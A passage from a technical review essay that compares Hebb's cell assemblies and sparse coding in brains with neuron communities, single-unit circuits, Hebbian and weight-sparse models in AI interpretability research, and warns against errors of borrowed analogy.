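Some of this would happen by chance. The tests can use any consecutive stretch of a community's list of layers, so a community with units in ten layers has 55 chances to pass on each prompt, and there are thousands of communities. Shilov and colleagues therefore swapped units between communities at random within each layer, which preserved the communities' sizes and layers and the number of communities each unit belonged to. The shuffled communities covered 2.91 per cent of prompts. The main text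 compares this figure with the 10.3 per cent, but the shuffled result comes from a smaller experiment with one million discovery prompts. In that experiment the real communities covered 9.94 per cent, about 3.4 times as many prompts as the shuffled ones.

The smaller experiment also complicates the analogy with brains. Neuroscientists usually find assemblies by looking for neurons that fire together. When Shilov and colleagues ranked units by strength of activity, without the gradient, the resulting communities covered between 2.5 and 2.7 per cent of prompts, slightly less than the shuffled ones. The shuffled communities had an advantage, because the better method had selected their units. Even so, in this model strong joint activity is a poor guide to which units produce a prediction together. If the same were true of cortex, a search for correlated firing could find many groups that have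 little effect on behaviour.

The 10.3 per cent isn't an upper limit. The method analyses only the last token, so it can't connect units that process the numbers at earlier tokens in "2 + 5 =" with units that add them at the last one. It also excludes the last two layers, and may miss mechanisms that the model rarely used on the discovery text. At each value of γ a unit can belong to only one community, though pooling the six divisions allows some overlap.

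### Circuits made of single units

Grouping neurons into communities, as Shafran and colleagues did, is useful only if the model's own neurons are a sensible starting point for analysis. Most interpretability researchers had stopped believing this, which was one reason for building sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers should have compared SAE atoms with the units inside an MLP layer, not with the individual numbers in the layer's output to the residual stream. The units have a special status that the output numbers lack, because the layer applies its non-linear function to each unit separately. On sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the verb has to agree with "secretaries", circuits made of units were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of output numbers.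 A better attribution method reduced the circuit further, to about 200 units. Setting all the other units to their average output left the model's preference for the right verb almost unchanged, and setting the 200 to their average removed it. SAE atoms did no better. The units also need no reconstruction, so they leave no unexplained error.

The sentences followed four simple templates, so the result may not extend to tasks that are harder to define. Arora and colleagues also studied questions that require the model to get from a city to its state and then to that state's capital. Small sets of units represented the intermediate steps, and changing them changed the answer.

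In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* started a public argument with a stronger claim, that most units have one main job and that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. It reports that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of unit "poles" (the positive or negative side of a unit's output) have a single main job, 7 per cent have two related ones, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Cammarata argues that much of what looks polysemantic is a unit that expanded from its first job during training. For example, one unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself". An image unit that responded to both cats and cars, for years the standard example of a polysemantic unit, turned out to detect a V shape that both contain.

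This is close to Barlow's side of the old argument with Hebb, since it makes the single unit the thing to study. But Cammarata himself says the percentage depends heavily on what counts as one job. If any chain of associations can make two things related, nearly every unit will pass. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, adds that one can't read the figures as a jump from 1.7 per cent (the share that a 2023 project found interpretable) to 90 per cent. That project studied GPT-2 XL, and Cammarata now estimates about 70 per cent for 500 random units of the same model, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

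Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, offer firmer support for part of the claim by examining what a unit adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One unit in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and John the Evangelist, so activations that seem unrelated have the same effect on the output. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A unit could still contribute different concepts on different occasions, so this finding does not show that each unit has only one function. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, report that short descriptions can predict when a unit will be strongly active. They compare units with random directions,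 which is the right kind of control given Heap and colleagues' results with random networks.

These findings don't necessarily conflict with the evidence for superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, where all layers share the same limited space, but not in the MLP units, where she thinks it would cause too much interference. If she is right, a network could have fairly clear units even though separating the contents of its residual stream still requires something like an SAE.

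Even if we understood every unit, we would also need to study groups. In the Hindustan Times article, Nanda worries that a unit with an innocent description might contribute to something dangerous in combination with others. The weekday core is a harmless example of how a unit's effect can depend on other units. Its units help to name all seven days, and which day the model outputs depends on what else is active.

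### Communities and Hebb's six claims

Of the four candidates, neuron communities have the best causal evidence and are the only ones defined by their members' combined effect. The table compares all four with Hebb's claims and includes a proposed test for each.

| Hebb's claim | Neuron communities | A direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Co-firing | Partly met: members influence the same predictions, but need not be strongly active together | Compare the members' outputs over ordinary text |
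| Mutual excitation | At most half possible: earlier members could excite later ones | Compare the weights between members with those between similar non-members |
| Completion | Untested | Activate some members and record the rest |
| Persistence | Untested: the experiments cover one token | Follow the members while the model writes on |
| Learning | Met in outcome, by a different rule: training set the weights | Trace the groups through training |
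| Overlap | Barely testable: each division puts a unit in one group | Use a clustering method that allows shared members |

The test for excitation is practical because all of a transformer's weights are available. In a simplified MLP layer, unit *i* multiplies a fixed vector $v_i$ by its output and adds the result to the residual stream. A unit *j* in a later layer takes the dot product of the stream with another fixed vector, $k_j$. Apart from rescaling between layers, the direct effect of *i* on the input of *j* is therefore proportional to $v_i\cdot k_j$. The nearest equivalent of the wiring rule in mouse visual cortex would be that a positive output of *i* raises the input of *j* more often for pairs within a community than for comparable pairs outside it. The comparison pairs should come from the same layers and be equally influential, for the same reason that Ding and colleagues needed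 near misses. Shilov and colleagues leave the internal organisation of communities to later work, but suggest that some may be circuits with successive steps and others may repeat the same contribution in several layers.

Gradient descent and Hebb's rule both change the weight between two units in proportion to the sender's output, *x*. The other factor is the receiver's activity, *y*, in Hebb's rule and the effect of the receiver's input on the error in gradient descent. Under gradient descent, two units that are always active together therefore form no connection unless it helps the network's predictions. This might be why joint activity was such a poor guide to communities, though nobody has tested that explanation.

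### Redundancy and pattern completion

Shilov and colleagues zeroed each of the 64 subsets of the six units in the "an" community on 100 prompts where the community had passed. As before, they kept the other MLP units in the same layers at zero, except for the always-on ones.

| Members kept | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| all six | 0.06 |
| any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
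| layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| layer 14 alone | 0.68 |
| none | 4.56 |

The unit in layer 14 has the largest effect on its own, but the other five compensate almost completely when it is removed. In the community that copies names from the text, by contrast, removing a single unit raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

Part of the group achieves what the whole does, which shows redundancy rather than pattern completion. In pattern completion, the missing members become active, but in these experiments they can't, because the researchers hold them at zero. Suppose three units each detect "an" independently and each add 3 to the score of vowel words, and a score of 3 is enough to produce the right answer. Any one of them is then sufficient with the other two silent, even if no connection joins them. An assembly of connected cells would also tolerate the loss of a member, so redundancy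 fits Hebb's theory, but it fits independent detectors just as well.

The figures are some evidence for independent detectors here. The layer 14 unit still produces most of the effect when it is the only member left, so most of its drive must come from somewhere other than the earlier members. The obvious source is the word "an" itself, carried forward in the residual stream. Adding the layer 5 unit lowers the divergence from 0.68 to 0.07, which could be because it excites the layer 14 unit or because it contributes separately. Recording the layer 14 unit's output with and without the layer 5 unit would distinguish these explanations.

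A proper test of completion would use a prompt where the community is normally quiet, such as one ending in "a". The researcher would set the units in layers 2 and 5 to the values they usually have after "an", then record the units in layers 8 to 14. If these later units turned on, and did so less when unrelated units were changed by the same amount, the community would be able to complete itself from its early members. Its late members could never activate the early ones within a forward pass, whereas a cue to any sufficiently large part of Hebb's assembly should activate the rest.

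### What a transformer has in place of recurrence

Attention layers do something that resembles recall from a part. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a recurrent network that stores patterns through a Hebbian rule and, starting from a fragment of one, settles into the whole. Hubert Ramsauer, Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues showed in *Hopfield Networks Is All You Need* (2020) that one step of a modern version has the same form as attention. If the columns of *X* are the stored patterns and ξ is the cue, the step is

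$$\xi^{\text{new}} = X\,\mathrm{softmax}(\beta X^{\top}\xi)$$

The product $X^{\top}\xi$ measures how well each pattern matches the cue. Softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and a larger β gives more of the weight to the best match.

Suppose a memory stores three patterns, (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1), and the cue is (1, 0, 1, 0), which contains only the first and third entries of the first pattern. The matches are 2, 0 and 0. With β = 2, the weights are 0.965, 0.018 and 0.018, and the result is approximately (1.00, 0.96, 0.93, 0.96), so one step almost restores the missing entries. Ramsauer and colleagues proved that the number of patterns such a memory can hold grows exponentially with their length, provided the patterns are different enough. When they are too similar, the step returns an average of several.

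In a transformer, the cue is a vector computed from the current token, called the query. Each token it can attend to supplies a key, which the query is matched against, and a value, which attention returns. Without the softmax, the result would be

$$\sum_i v_i\,(k_i\cdot q) = \Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}\Big)\,q$$

where *q* is the query and $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value of token *i*. The matrix in brackets is exactly what the simplest Hebbian rule would build if it strengthened connections between each key and its value. The likeness to Hebb is therefore more than verbal, but it concerns a different kind of memory. The stored items are the tokens of the present text, and they are gone when the text is, whereas an assembly's connections last. The value can also differ completely from the key, so attention may return something associated with the cue instead of the rest of the same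 pattern.

Lasting associations are stored in the weights, including those of the MLP layers. Shafran and colleagues cite two earlier views of these layers as memories. In one, each unit detects a pattern and adds a stored vector in response, while in the other, the whole layer's activity is the key that retrieves a stored vector. On either view, a partial match can retrieve a complete stored vector in one step. Hebb used a single mechanism to explain both learning an association and recalling it from a fragment. In a transformer, these functions are split between MLP layers, which hold associations learned in training, and attention layers, which search the current text. The two kinds of layer may also work together. Some attention heads, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Shilov and colleagues think that their name-copying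 community may work alongside such heads, but they haven't tested this.

Persistence also depends on the text. On each new pass, attention can read the keys and values that the model computed for earlier tokens. These are a fixed record of past activity, whereas a reverberating assembly stays active. The new token provides a second way for activity to persist. A community that promotes football vocabulary can help produce the word "goalkeeper", which may then activate the community again on the next pass. This loop would run through the model's own output, once per token.

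Activity in the community fifty tokens later would not establish such a loop, because the prompt about football is usually still in the text and so the stimulus hasn't ended in Hebb's sense. An experimenter could zero the community only while the model writes its first twenty tokens, then restore it and record its later activity. If it were less active than in an undisturbed run, that would mean its earlier activity normally helps sustain it. Repeating the experiment with the first twenty tokens fixed in advance would show whether the effect depends on the words or on the stored keys and values.

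## Networks designed to form assemblies or sparse circuits

Some researchers have built networks whose rules favour assemblies or sparse wiring from the start, unlike Llama and GPT-2, which were not designed to contain assemblies. If the structure appears, it is at least possible, and a comparison with an ordinary network shows how much accuracy the designed network loses or how much more computing power it needs. The result can't show that ordinary networks have the structure too, because the designer built in the cause. To draw that conclusion by Hesse's standard, one would first have to find the same cause at work in the ordinary network.

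### Assembly Calculus

Christos Papadimitriou, Santosh Vempala and colleagues introduced the Assembly Calculus in 2020 to study what a brain could compute with assemblies. The model consists of areas with *n* units each, which stand for excitatory neurons, and has three rules.

- The wiring is random, and any unit connects to any other with probability *p*.
- At each time step, only the *k* units in an area that receive the most input fire. This cap takes the place of inhibition.
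- If a unit fires and a unit it connects to fires at the next step, the weight between them is multiplied by 1 + β.

In the basic operation, called projection, a fixed group of units in area A fires repeatedly, and an assembly forms in area B to represent it. Suppose the group in A has 1,000 units, B has a million, *k* is 1,000, *p* is 1 per cent and β is 0.1.

1. The group in A fires. On average, a unit in B has ten connections from the group, but chance gives some units many more. The 1,000 units that fire in B have at least 21 each.
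2. The connections from A to these winners grow by 10 per cent.
3. The group in A fires again. Units in B now also receive input from the first winners in B, which favours some units that lost the first time. About 400 of the first 1,000 winners fire again, and newcomers replace the rest.
4. As the steps repeat, the connections from A to the regular winners keep growing, and so do the connections among the winners themselves. Fewer newcomers break in each time, until the same units fire at nearly every step.

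Papadimitriou and colleagues proved that this process converges with high probability. If β is large enough, only slightly more than *k* units ever fire during the process. They also defined operations that make two assemblies overlap more or that link two assemblies to a new one, and showed that these operations can in principle carry out arbitrary computations.

The proofs show that random wiring, a cap and a Hebbian rule are enough to form assemblies, but not that cortex works this way. For example, the cap applies equally to all units in an area, whereas Reimann and colleagues found that inhibition in the mouse has specific targets. An assembly in this model begins as a module in that its units are used together, and the growing weights then make it a module in its wiring too. The experimenter knows which group in A each assembly represents, so interpretability doesn't need to be measured.

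The cap also prevents two different assemblies of *k* units from both being fully active in an area at once, because exactly *k* units fire there.

### Several assemblies at once

Max Garagnani and colleagues have built networks without this limit. They call these networks brain-constrained because the design copies the anatomy and physiology of cortex instead of using whatever works best. One version has six areas in a chain, each with 625 excitatory and 625 inhibitory units, for a total of 7,500 units. Sparse, random connections run both ways between neighbouring areas. The learning rule strengthens a connection when the two units it joins are active together and weakens it when only one is active.

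The modellers trained this network on 12 pairs of patterns, with each pattern activating 19 units. They presented the two patterns of a pair together, one to the first area and one to the last. After 3,000 presentations, each pair had its own assembly, with most of its strongly active members in the four areas between. Any two assemblies shared less than 5 per cent of their units on average. An assembly could stay active without input, so the model has the persistence Hebb described. The model was less good at completing patterns. When one of the assemblies was active by itself, only two or three of the 19 units of its original pattern became active again in the first area.

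Garagnani argues that such networks, unlike standard feed-forward networks, can keep two separately learned items active at once without mixing them up. (He calls this superposition, but he doesn't mean the hypothesis about features and dimensions.) People do this whenever they understand a sentence about an apple and a car, even if they have never seen the two together. On his account, a standard network represents every item as a pattern over the same units, because backpropagation, which calculates each weight's share of the error, spreads corrections over many weights. A green apple and a yellow pear could then add up to the same pattern as a yellow apple and a green pear, which is the problem described earlier with the red circle and blue square.

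In his demonstration, one assembly was already active when an input activated a second. Both were then fully active, although the network had never been exposed to them together. When the input stopped, the second assembly faded and the first stayed active. The model therefore held two items at once only while external input sustained one of them, which is less than working memory requires.

A bigger problem with the argument against standard networks is that a network has learned only some of the possible vectors. Garagnani points out that infinitely many pairs of vectors have the same sum, but 12 learned patterns form only 66 pairs, and their sums will nearly always differ. For example, the patterns (1, 0) and (1, 1) overlap, but if the network has learned only these two, a sum of (2, 1) means that both are present. Patterns therefore don't have to be separate for a later layer to tell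 which ones are active.

The fruit example also depends on whether each network represents whole items or separate features. Garagnani's model has one assembly for each whole item. If it had separate assemblies for green, yellow, apple and pear, activating all four would be just as ambiguous as adding the patterns. Conversely, a network trained by gradient descent could learn features for whole combinations. Transformers avoid much of the problem by giving each token its own activation vector. The vectors for "apple" and "car" are at different positions, and attention can read either one without first adding them together.

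Keeping assemblies apart also limits how many an area can hold. If each assembly used 19 of an area's 625 units and none overlapped, the area would have room for only 32, far fewer than the number of almost perpendicular directions. Garagnani acknowledges another disadvantage. An assembly responds to a slightly altered input either fully or not at all, while overlapping patterns can change gradually. He thinks the cortex may use both kinds of code.

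It is also uncertain how much of the difference between such models and standard networks comes from the Hebbian rule. Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026) compared learning rules more directly in *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints*. They gave networks the same precomputed features of video clips with sound, matched their sparsity, and trained them with either backpropagation or a version of Oja's rule that keeps weights nonnegative. They then estimated how much information about the input a network retained for a given amount of information about the correct label.

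The Hebbian networks retained less than sparse networks trained with backpropagation, so their representations were more economical. But shallow backpropagation networks that also had non-negative weights did about as well, so much of the advantage may come from restricting the weights rather than from Hebb's rule. The Hebbian networks were also slightly less accurate on some datasets, and Inoue and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off.

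### The Dragon Hatchling

None of these Hebbian networks can write a sentence. Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025), in *The Dragon Hatchling*, describe a language model in which Hebbian updates serve as the working memory. They work at the company Pathway, which developed the model. It has two kinds of connection between units. Training fixes one kind, and the other changes with every token the model reads. Leaving out a term that weakens old contributions, the changing part is

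$$\sigma_t = \sigma_{t-1} + y_t x_t^{\top}$$

where *y* lists the activity of the units in one layer and *x* their activity in the next. An entry of σ, which Kosowski and colleagues call a synapse, grows only when both of its units are active. This is the simplest Hebbian formula. The model consults the memory by multiplying σ by its current activity, so units that were active together earlier in the text influence one another more strongly.

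Summing this over all earlier tokens gives the same kind of matrix that attention reduces to without the softmax. Kosowski and colleagues use this equivalence deliberately and describe their memory as linear attention between a very large number of units. The model therefore keeps a form of attention instead of replacing it with a more brain-like mechanism.

All their experiments used a simplified version that runs efficiently on ordinary graphics processors, and they trained its permanent weights with backpropagation. They also tried training it without sending error signals back through earlier tokens. The model could still produce some language but no longer match concepts between languages when translating. The Hebbian memory is therefore useful because ordinary training determines what the rest of the network stores in it.

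The Dragon Hatchling performed about as well on tasks such as translation as GPT-2-type transformers with the same number of parameters, from 10 million to a billion, trained on the same data. However, the version that matched the transformer at every size on translation had extra gates that the basic design lacks. GPT-2's architecture also dates from 2019, and a billion parameters is now small for a language model. The evidence comes from Pathway, the company that developed the model. Pathway has published the code, so others can repeat the comparison, and the evidence would be more convincing if they got the same result.

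About 5 per cent of the values in *y* are above zero at any time, although nothing in training penalises activity. In one test, the model read a random eight-letter word eight times in a row. Between 4 and 7.5 per cent of the units in its second layer were active while it was memorising the word, and about 2.5 per cent during the repetitions. Having few units active at once is population sparseness, and the drop during the repetitions fits Barlow's idea that a code shouldn't use impulses to signal what is already expected.

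The claim about synapses with a single meaning has much less support. Kosowski and colleagues searched σ for entries whose values distinguished sentences about a concept from other sentences, and found one for currencies and one for countries. Both responded in English and French, for example to "British Pound" and "livre sterling". To test the currency synapse, they had ChatGPT write 50 sentences about European currencies and 50 about European politics that didn't mention currencies. A randomly chosen currency sentence gave a higher value than a randomly chosen politics sentence about 95 per cent of the time.

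That is a strong result for one synapse and one contrast, but a search through millions of entries will find some that suit almost any concept. The test also doesn't rule out a broader meaning, such as finance or trade, and a correlation can't show that changing the synapse would change the translation. The trained model never stores σ, which would have more than a billion entries per layer in a model with 32,768 units. It stores a compressed version with about 8 million numbers, and the researchers reconstruct the synapses afterwards. The currency synapse is therefore not a separate part of the model that one could remove.

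The claim that modules emerge is about wiring. In a model with 24 million parameters, Kosowski and colleagues calculated how strongly each unit's activity feeds into every other unit, and kept only the strongest positive links. In the set of 8,192 units they studied most closely, Q, the measure that Béna and Goodman used, stayed high even with more than a million links. Random networks with that many links scored close to zero. The model wasn't explicitly trained to be modular. But Béna and Goodman found in their own networks that a high Q doesn't establish whether the modules do different jobs.

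An experiment on merging models is more informative about function. The researchers trained a small model to translate between English and Spanish, then continued training one copy on French and another on Portuguese. They joined the two copies by placing their units side by side and averaging the few parameters that didn't belong to particular units. Without further training, the merged model translated French and Portuguese into English almost as well as the separate models, with an error of 0.40 for French, against 0.36 for the French model. When translating from English, the two halves interfered with each other. The merged model mixed up the languages, and the error for English to French rose from 0.31 to 0.77.

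### Charging for long connections

A designer can also act on the wiring directly. Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark did this in 2023 with brain-inspired modular training. In a brain, long fibres take up space and energy. The method gives every unit a position and adds a cost for long connections to the network's error,

$$\lambda\sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,|w_{ij}|$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between units *i* and *j*. Gradient descent can shrink a costly weight but can't move a unit, so the program also tries swapping the positions of units in the same layer. A weight of 2 across a distance of 3 costs 6λ. If a swap reduces the distance to 1, the cost falls to 2λ and the network still calculates exactly the same thing.

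In small networks that learned mathematical formulas, independent parts of a formula ended up in visibly separate parts of the network. These are modules in the sense of wiring, and the researchers judged interpretability mainly by looking at diagrams of the networks. A follow-up with Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete applied the method to recurrent networks, also small, trained on a set of simple cognitive tasks. Units with similar functions moved close together and connected to one another, forming modules that were both wired together and used together.

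### Transformers with very few weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI limited the number of connections instead of their length. They trained transformers on Python code, and after every training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was left. The researchers reasoned that a unit with few connections can't easily spread a concept over many other units.

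To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could still do it while every other part stayed fixed at its average activity. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer. Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models (ordinary ones, with nearly all weights in use) that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance, so its parts were necessary as well as sufficient for the task.

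The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One unit in an early layer detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all the tokens so far. Suppose the cut-off for a nested list is an average of 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens has an average of 0.2 and gets two closing brackets. If the list grows to 20 tokens, the average drops to 0.1, and we would expect the model to close it with only one. Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit and then found it in the complete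 model. This is better evidence that they understood the circuit than a diagram would be. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they may also rely on an average, although other mechanisms could fail on long lists too.

These circuits are modules in the sense that their parts are used together, much like the neuron communities in Llama, but the wiring doesn't isolate them. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only 9 of them. The main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and Gao and colleagues left out other components with another 1,217. They hand-picked the three circuits they studied because these looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

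The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability. If the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues haven't managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect the method to ever produce a frontier model.

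They hope instead to learn about dense models by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activation vectors of each into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. This is evidence that the dense model represents the type of quotation mark, but not that it uses the same circuit, since the training forces the two models to match.

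### Testing single weights

Studying small circuits for chosen tasks might make the whole network look more interpretable than it is. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore sampled non-zero weights from the MLP layers regardless of their function. For each one, they set the weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "after a word for speaking". Each rule could apply to at most half of all tokens.

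They tested a rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't. Suppose that removing the weight raises the model's loss by 0.010. If restoring it only where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.002, the rule accounts for 80 per cent of the effect. If restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply leaves an increase of 0.009, those places account for 10 per cent. The score is the lower of 80 and 90 (100 minus 10), so this rule scores 80 and passes the threshold of 75. The table gives the percentage of weights with a rule that passed.

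| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new text | Reliably, over ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| trained on simple stories, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| trained on simple stories, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The two models trained on stories give the fairest comparison, because they have the same architecture and training text. The sparse one has about six times as many reliably interpretable weights. But even in the best model, 85 per cent of the non-zero weights have no short rule that passes the strictest test, so small circuits for selected tasks don't make the whole network interpretable.

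The results of Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also reflect how large an effect a single weight has. In the sparse models, a fair number of weights have a large effect on their own, and about a quarter of those are reliably interpretable. Dense models have hardly any weights with such an effect, because they spread each function over many weights. The dense models' low scores may therefore mean that a single weight is the wrong unit to explain, rather than that these models lack structure.

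## Errors that come with borrowed neuroscience concepts

If designers delete nearly all of a network's weights, the deletion explains why its circuits are sparse. For ordinary networks such as Llama and GPT-2, people may be tempted to explain sparse circuits by analogy with the brain.

1. Brains use sparse codes and cell assemblies.
2. Artificial networks consist of neurons joined in circuits, as brains do.
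3. Artificial networks produce many of the same results as brains, so they probably use sparse codes and assemblies too.
4. A method that assumes sparse codes or assemblies, and describes a network well, has therefore found the network's real parts.

Each step can lead to a different error, which is easy to miss when the step appears alone, for instance as the motivation for a new method.

### Treating an unsettled theory as a fact

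The claim that brains use sparse codes and assemblies combines two theories, and either could be true without the other. A code with one active neuron per image would be as sparse as possible but contain no assemblies, while assemblies that each included half of an area's neurons would not be sparse. Each theory also includes several claims, and someone who borrows "the cell assembly" as a package accepts the weakly supported claims along with the strong ones. Experiments provide much stronger evidence that part of a group can activate the rest than that learned excitation binds the group. For sparse coding, how sparse V1 looks depends on the measure.

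Neuroscientists have also changed their minds about what to study. Hu and colleagues describe how selective neurons, such as cells that respond to faces, were an early explanation of how the brain represents objects. Interest then moved to the information that many cells carry jointly, and later to how that joint activity changes over time. Research on artificial vision networks followed a similar path. Researchers found units that seemed to detect objects, then found that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much the network depended on it. Anyone who treated Barlow's neuron doctrine as settled in 1972 would have borrowed a theory that neuroscientists later revised.

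Researchers can still use an unsettled theory to decide what to look for. But an argument from analogy, in Hesse's sense, transfers a property from one system to another, so it can't be stronger than the evidence that the first system has that property.

### One word for two properties

The claim that brains and artificial networks both consist of "neurons" joined in "circuits" can lead to equivocation, the error of treating two meanings of a word as one. A fact about biological neurons doesn't necessarily hold for artificial ones just because they share a name.

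Using the word "neurons" for both cortical cells and the units of an artificial network makes claims about the cells seem to apply to the units. For example, it is a reasonable hypothesis about cortex that neurons strengthen their connections when one repeatedly helps to fire the other. But this is false of units trained by gradient descent, where a connection grows only if that reduces the error. "Circuit" is also ambiguous. The circuits in Hebb's theory were closed loops of cells. In interpretability research, a circuit is usually a set of parts that can still do a chosen task when the rest of the network can't contribute. Its size depends on the task and on how much accuracy the researcher requires, and it need not contain a loop.

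Confusion over "superposition" is harder to spot because both meanings concern artificial networks. In interpretability, it means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Garagnani uses it to mean that several separately learned assemblies are active at once. Either can occur without the other.

| Case | More features than dimensions? | Several items active at once? |
|---|---|---|
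| Three feature directions in a plane, one active | yes | no |
| Two perpendicular feature directions in a plane, both active | no | yes |

The assemblies in Garagnani's model share hardly any units, so there is little for an SAE to separate. Someone who reads that brains hold memories in superposition, and that SAEs undo superposition, could miss this and conclude that SAEs are the right tool for separating those memories.

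A borrowed term can also be accurate. "Sparse coding", for example, names the same mathematical objective whether the data are photographs or activation vectors. Writing down a term's definition in each field shows whether it means the same thing in both.

### Inferring a mechanism from a matching result

Artificial networks and brains both develop edge filters, but many training objectives produce such filters, so their presence in both is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Similar statistics of internal activity can be equally weak evidence. Jonas and Kording showed this with a microprocessor, whose activity shares some statistical features with that of brains.

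In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip through a microscope and mapped its 3,510 transistors and their connections accurately enough for a simulation to run video games. Jonas and Kording recorded the simulated chip while it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, then analysed the data as if they came from an animal. Jonas and Kording could check every conclusion because engineers know exactly how the chip works.

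| Method | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their connections | several "types" | there is only one physical type |
| Remove one transistor at a time | some removals stop a single game | no transistor is specific to a game |
| Relate each transistor's activity to the picture | a few depend strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel | the ones examined have no direct role in setting it |
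| Average the activity within regions | different regions show different rhythms, much as in brains | the rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Predict one region's activity from another's past | in Pitfall, no influence of the accumulator (which holds results of arithmetic) on the other small stores | it does influence them |

Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. That leaves at most 385 whose removal stopped only one or two games. It would be a mistake to call one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor" just because removing it stops only that game. Suppose a transistor carries a 1 from the lower half of a sum to the upper half, and only Donkey Kong needs such a sum while starting up. Removing the transistor would stop only Donkey Kong, even though its function is arithmetic.

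Most pairs of transistors were nearly uncorrelated, yet a model that treated 64 of them as independent badly mispredicted how many switched on together. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in recordings from neurons. Jonas and Kording also used a factorisation related to the one that Shafran and colleagues apply to language models. It described the activity while the chip ran Space Invaders with six signals, some of which closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. These signals are real and would be useful to someone without a manual, but they don't explain how the chip carries out an instruction.

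Jonas and Kording note that the chip, unlike a brain, is deterministic and was designed by a small team, and that a transistor has far fewer inputs than a neuron. They add that starting up a game never isolates a single operation, which made the effects of removing transistors harder to interpret. Their results therefore can't show that the methods fail on brains or on language models. Still, matching measurements aren't enough to infer a shared mechanism, because the chip's activity resembles brain activity on several standard measures even though its wiring is fixed and so can't contain groups bound by learning.

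### Mistaking what a method assumes for what it found

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes activation vectors with few active atoms because its training penalises using more, so this sparsity is an assumption of the method rather than a finding about the network. How accurately the SAE reconstructs the vectors with so few atoms could be a finding, but only after comparison with random networks, whose activations SAEs can also reconstruct well.

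Some assumptions are harder to see. Chris Olah, a founder of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a network's internal mechanisms from its parts, has recommended starting with the smallest parts and no prior theories. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, reply that the researcher still chooses which parts to examine, what to perturb and what to count as a response. Olah and colleagues list three assumptions behind most work in the field: that features are the basic unit, that weights connect them into circuits, and that the same features and circuits recur in different models. The results on random seeds and dictionary sizes show why at least the first assumption needs testing.

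One way to separate a method's assumptions from its findings is to apply it to something that can't have the property in question. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) did this with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which estimates brain activity from blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, they put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it 15 photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling. They then compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest.

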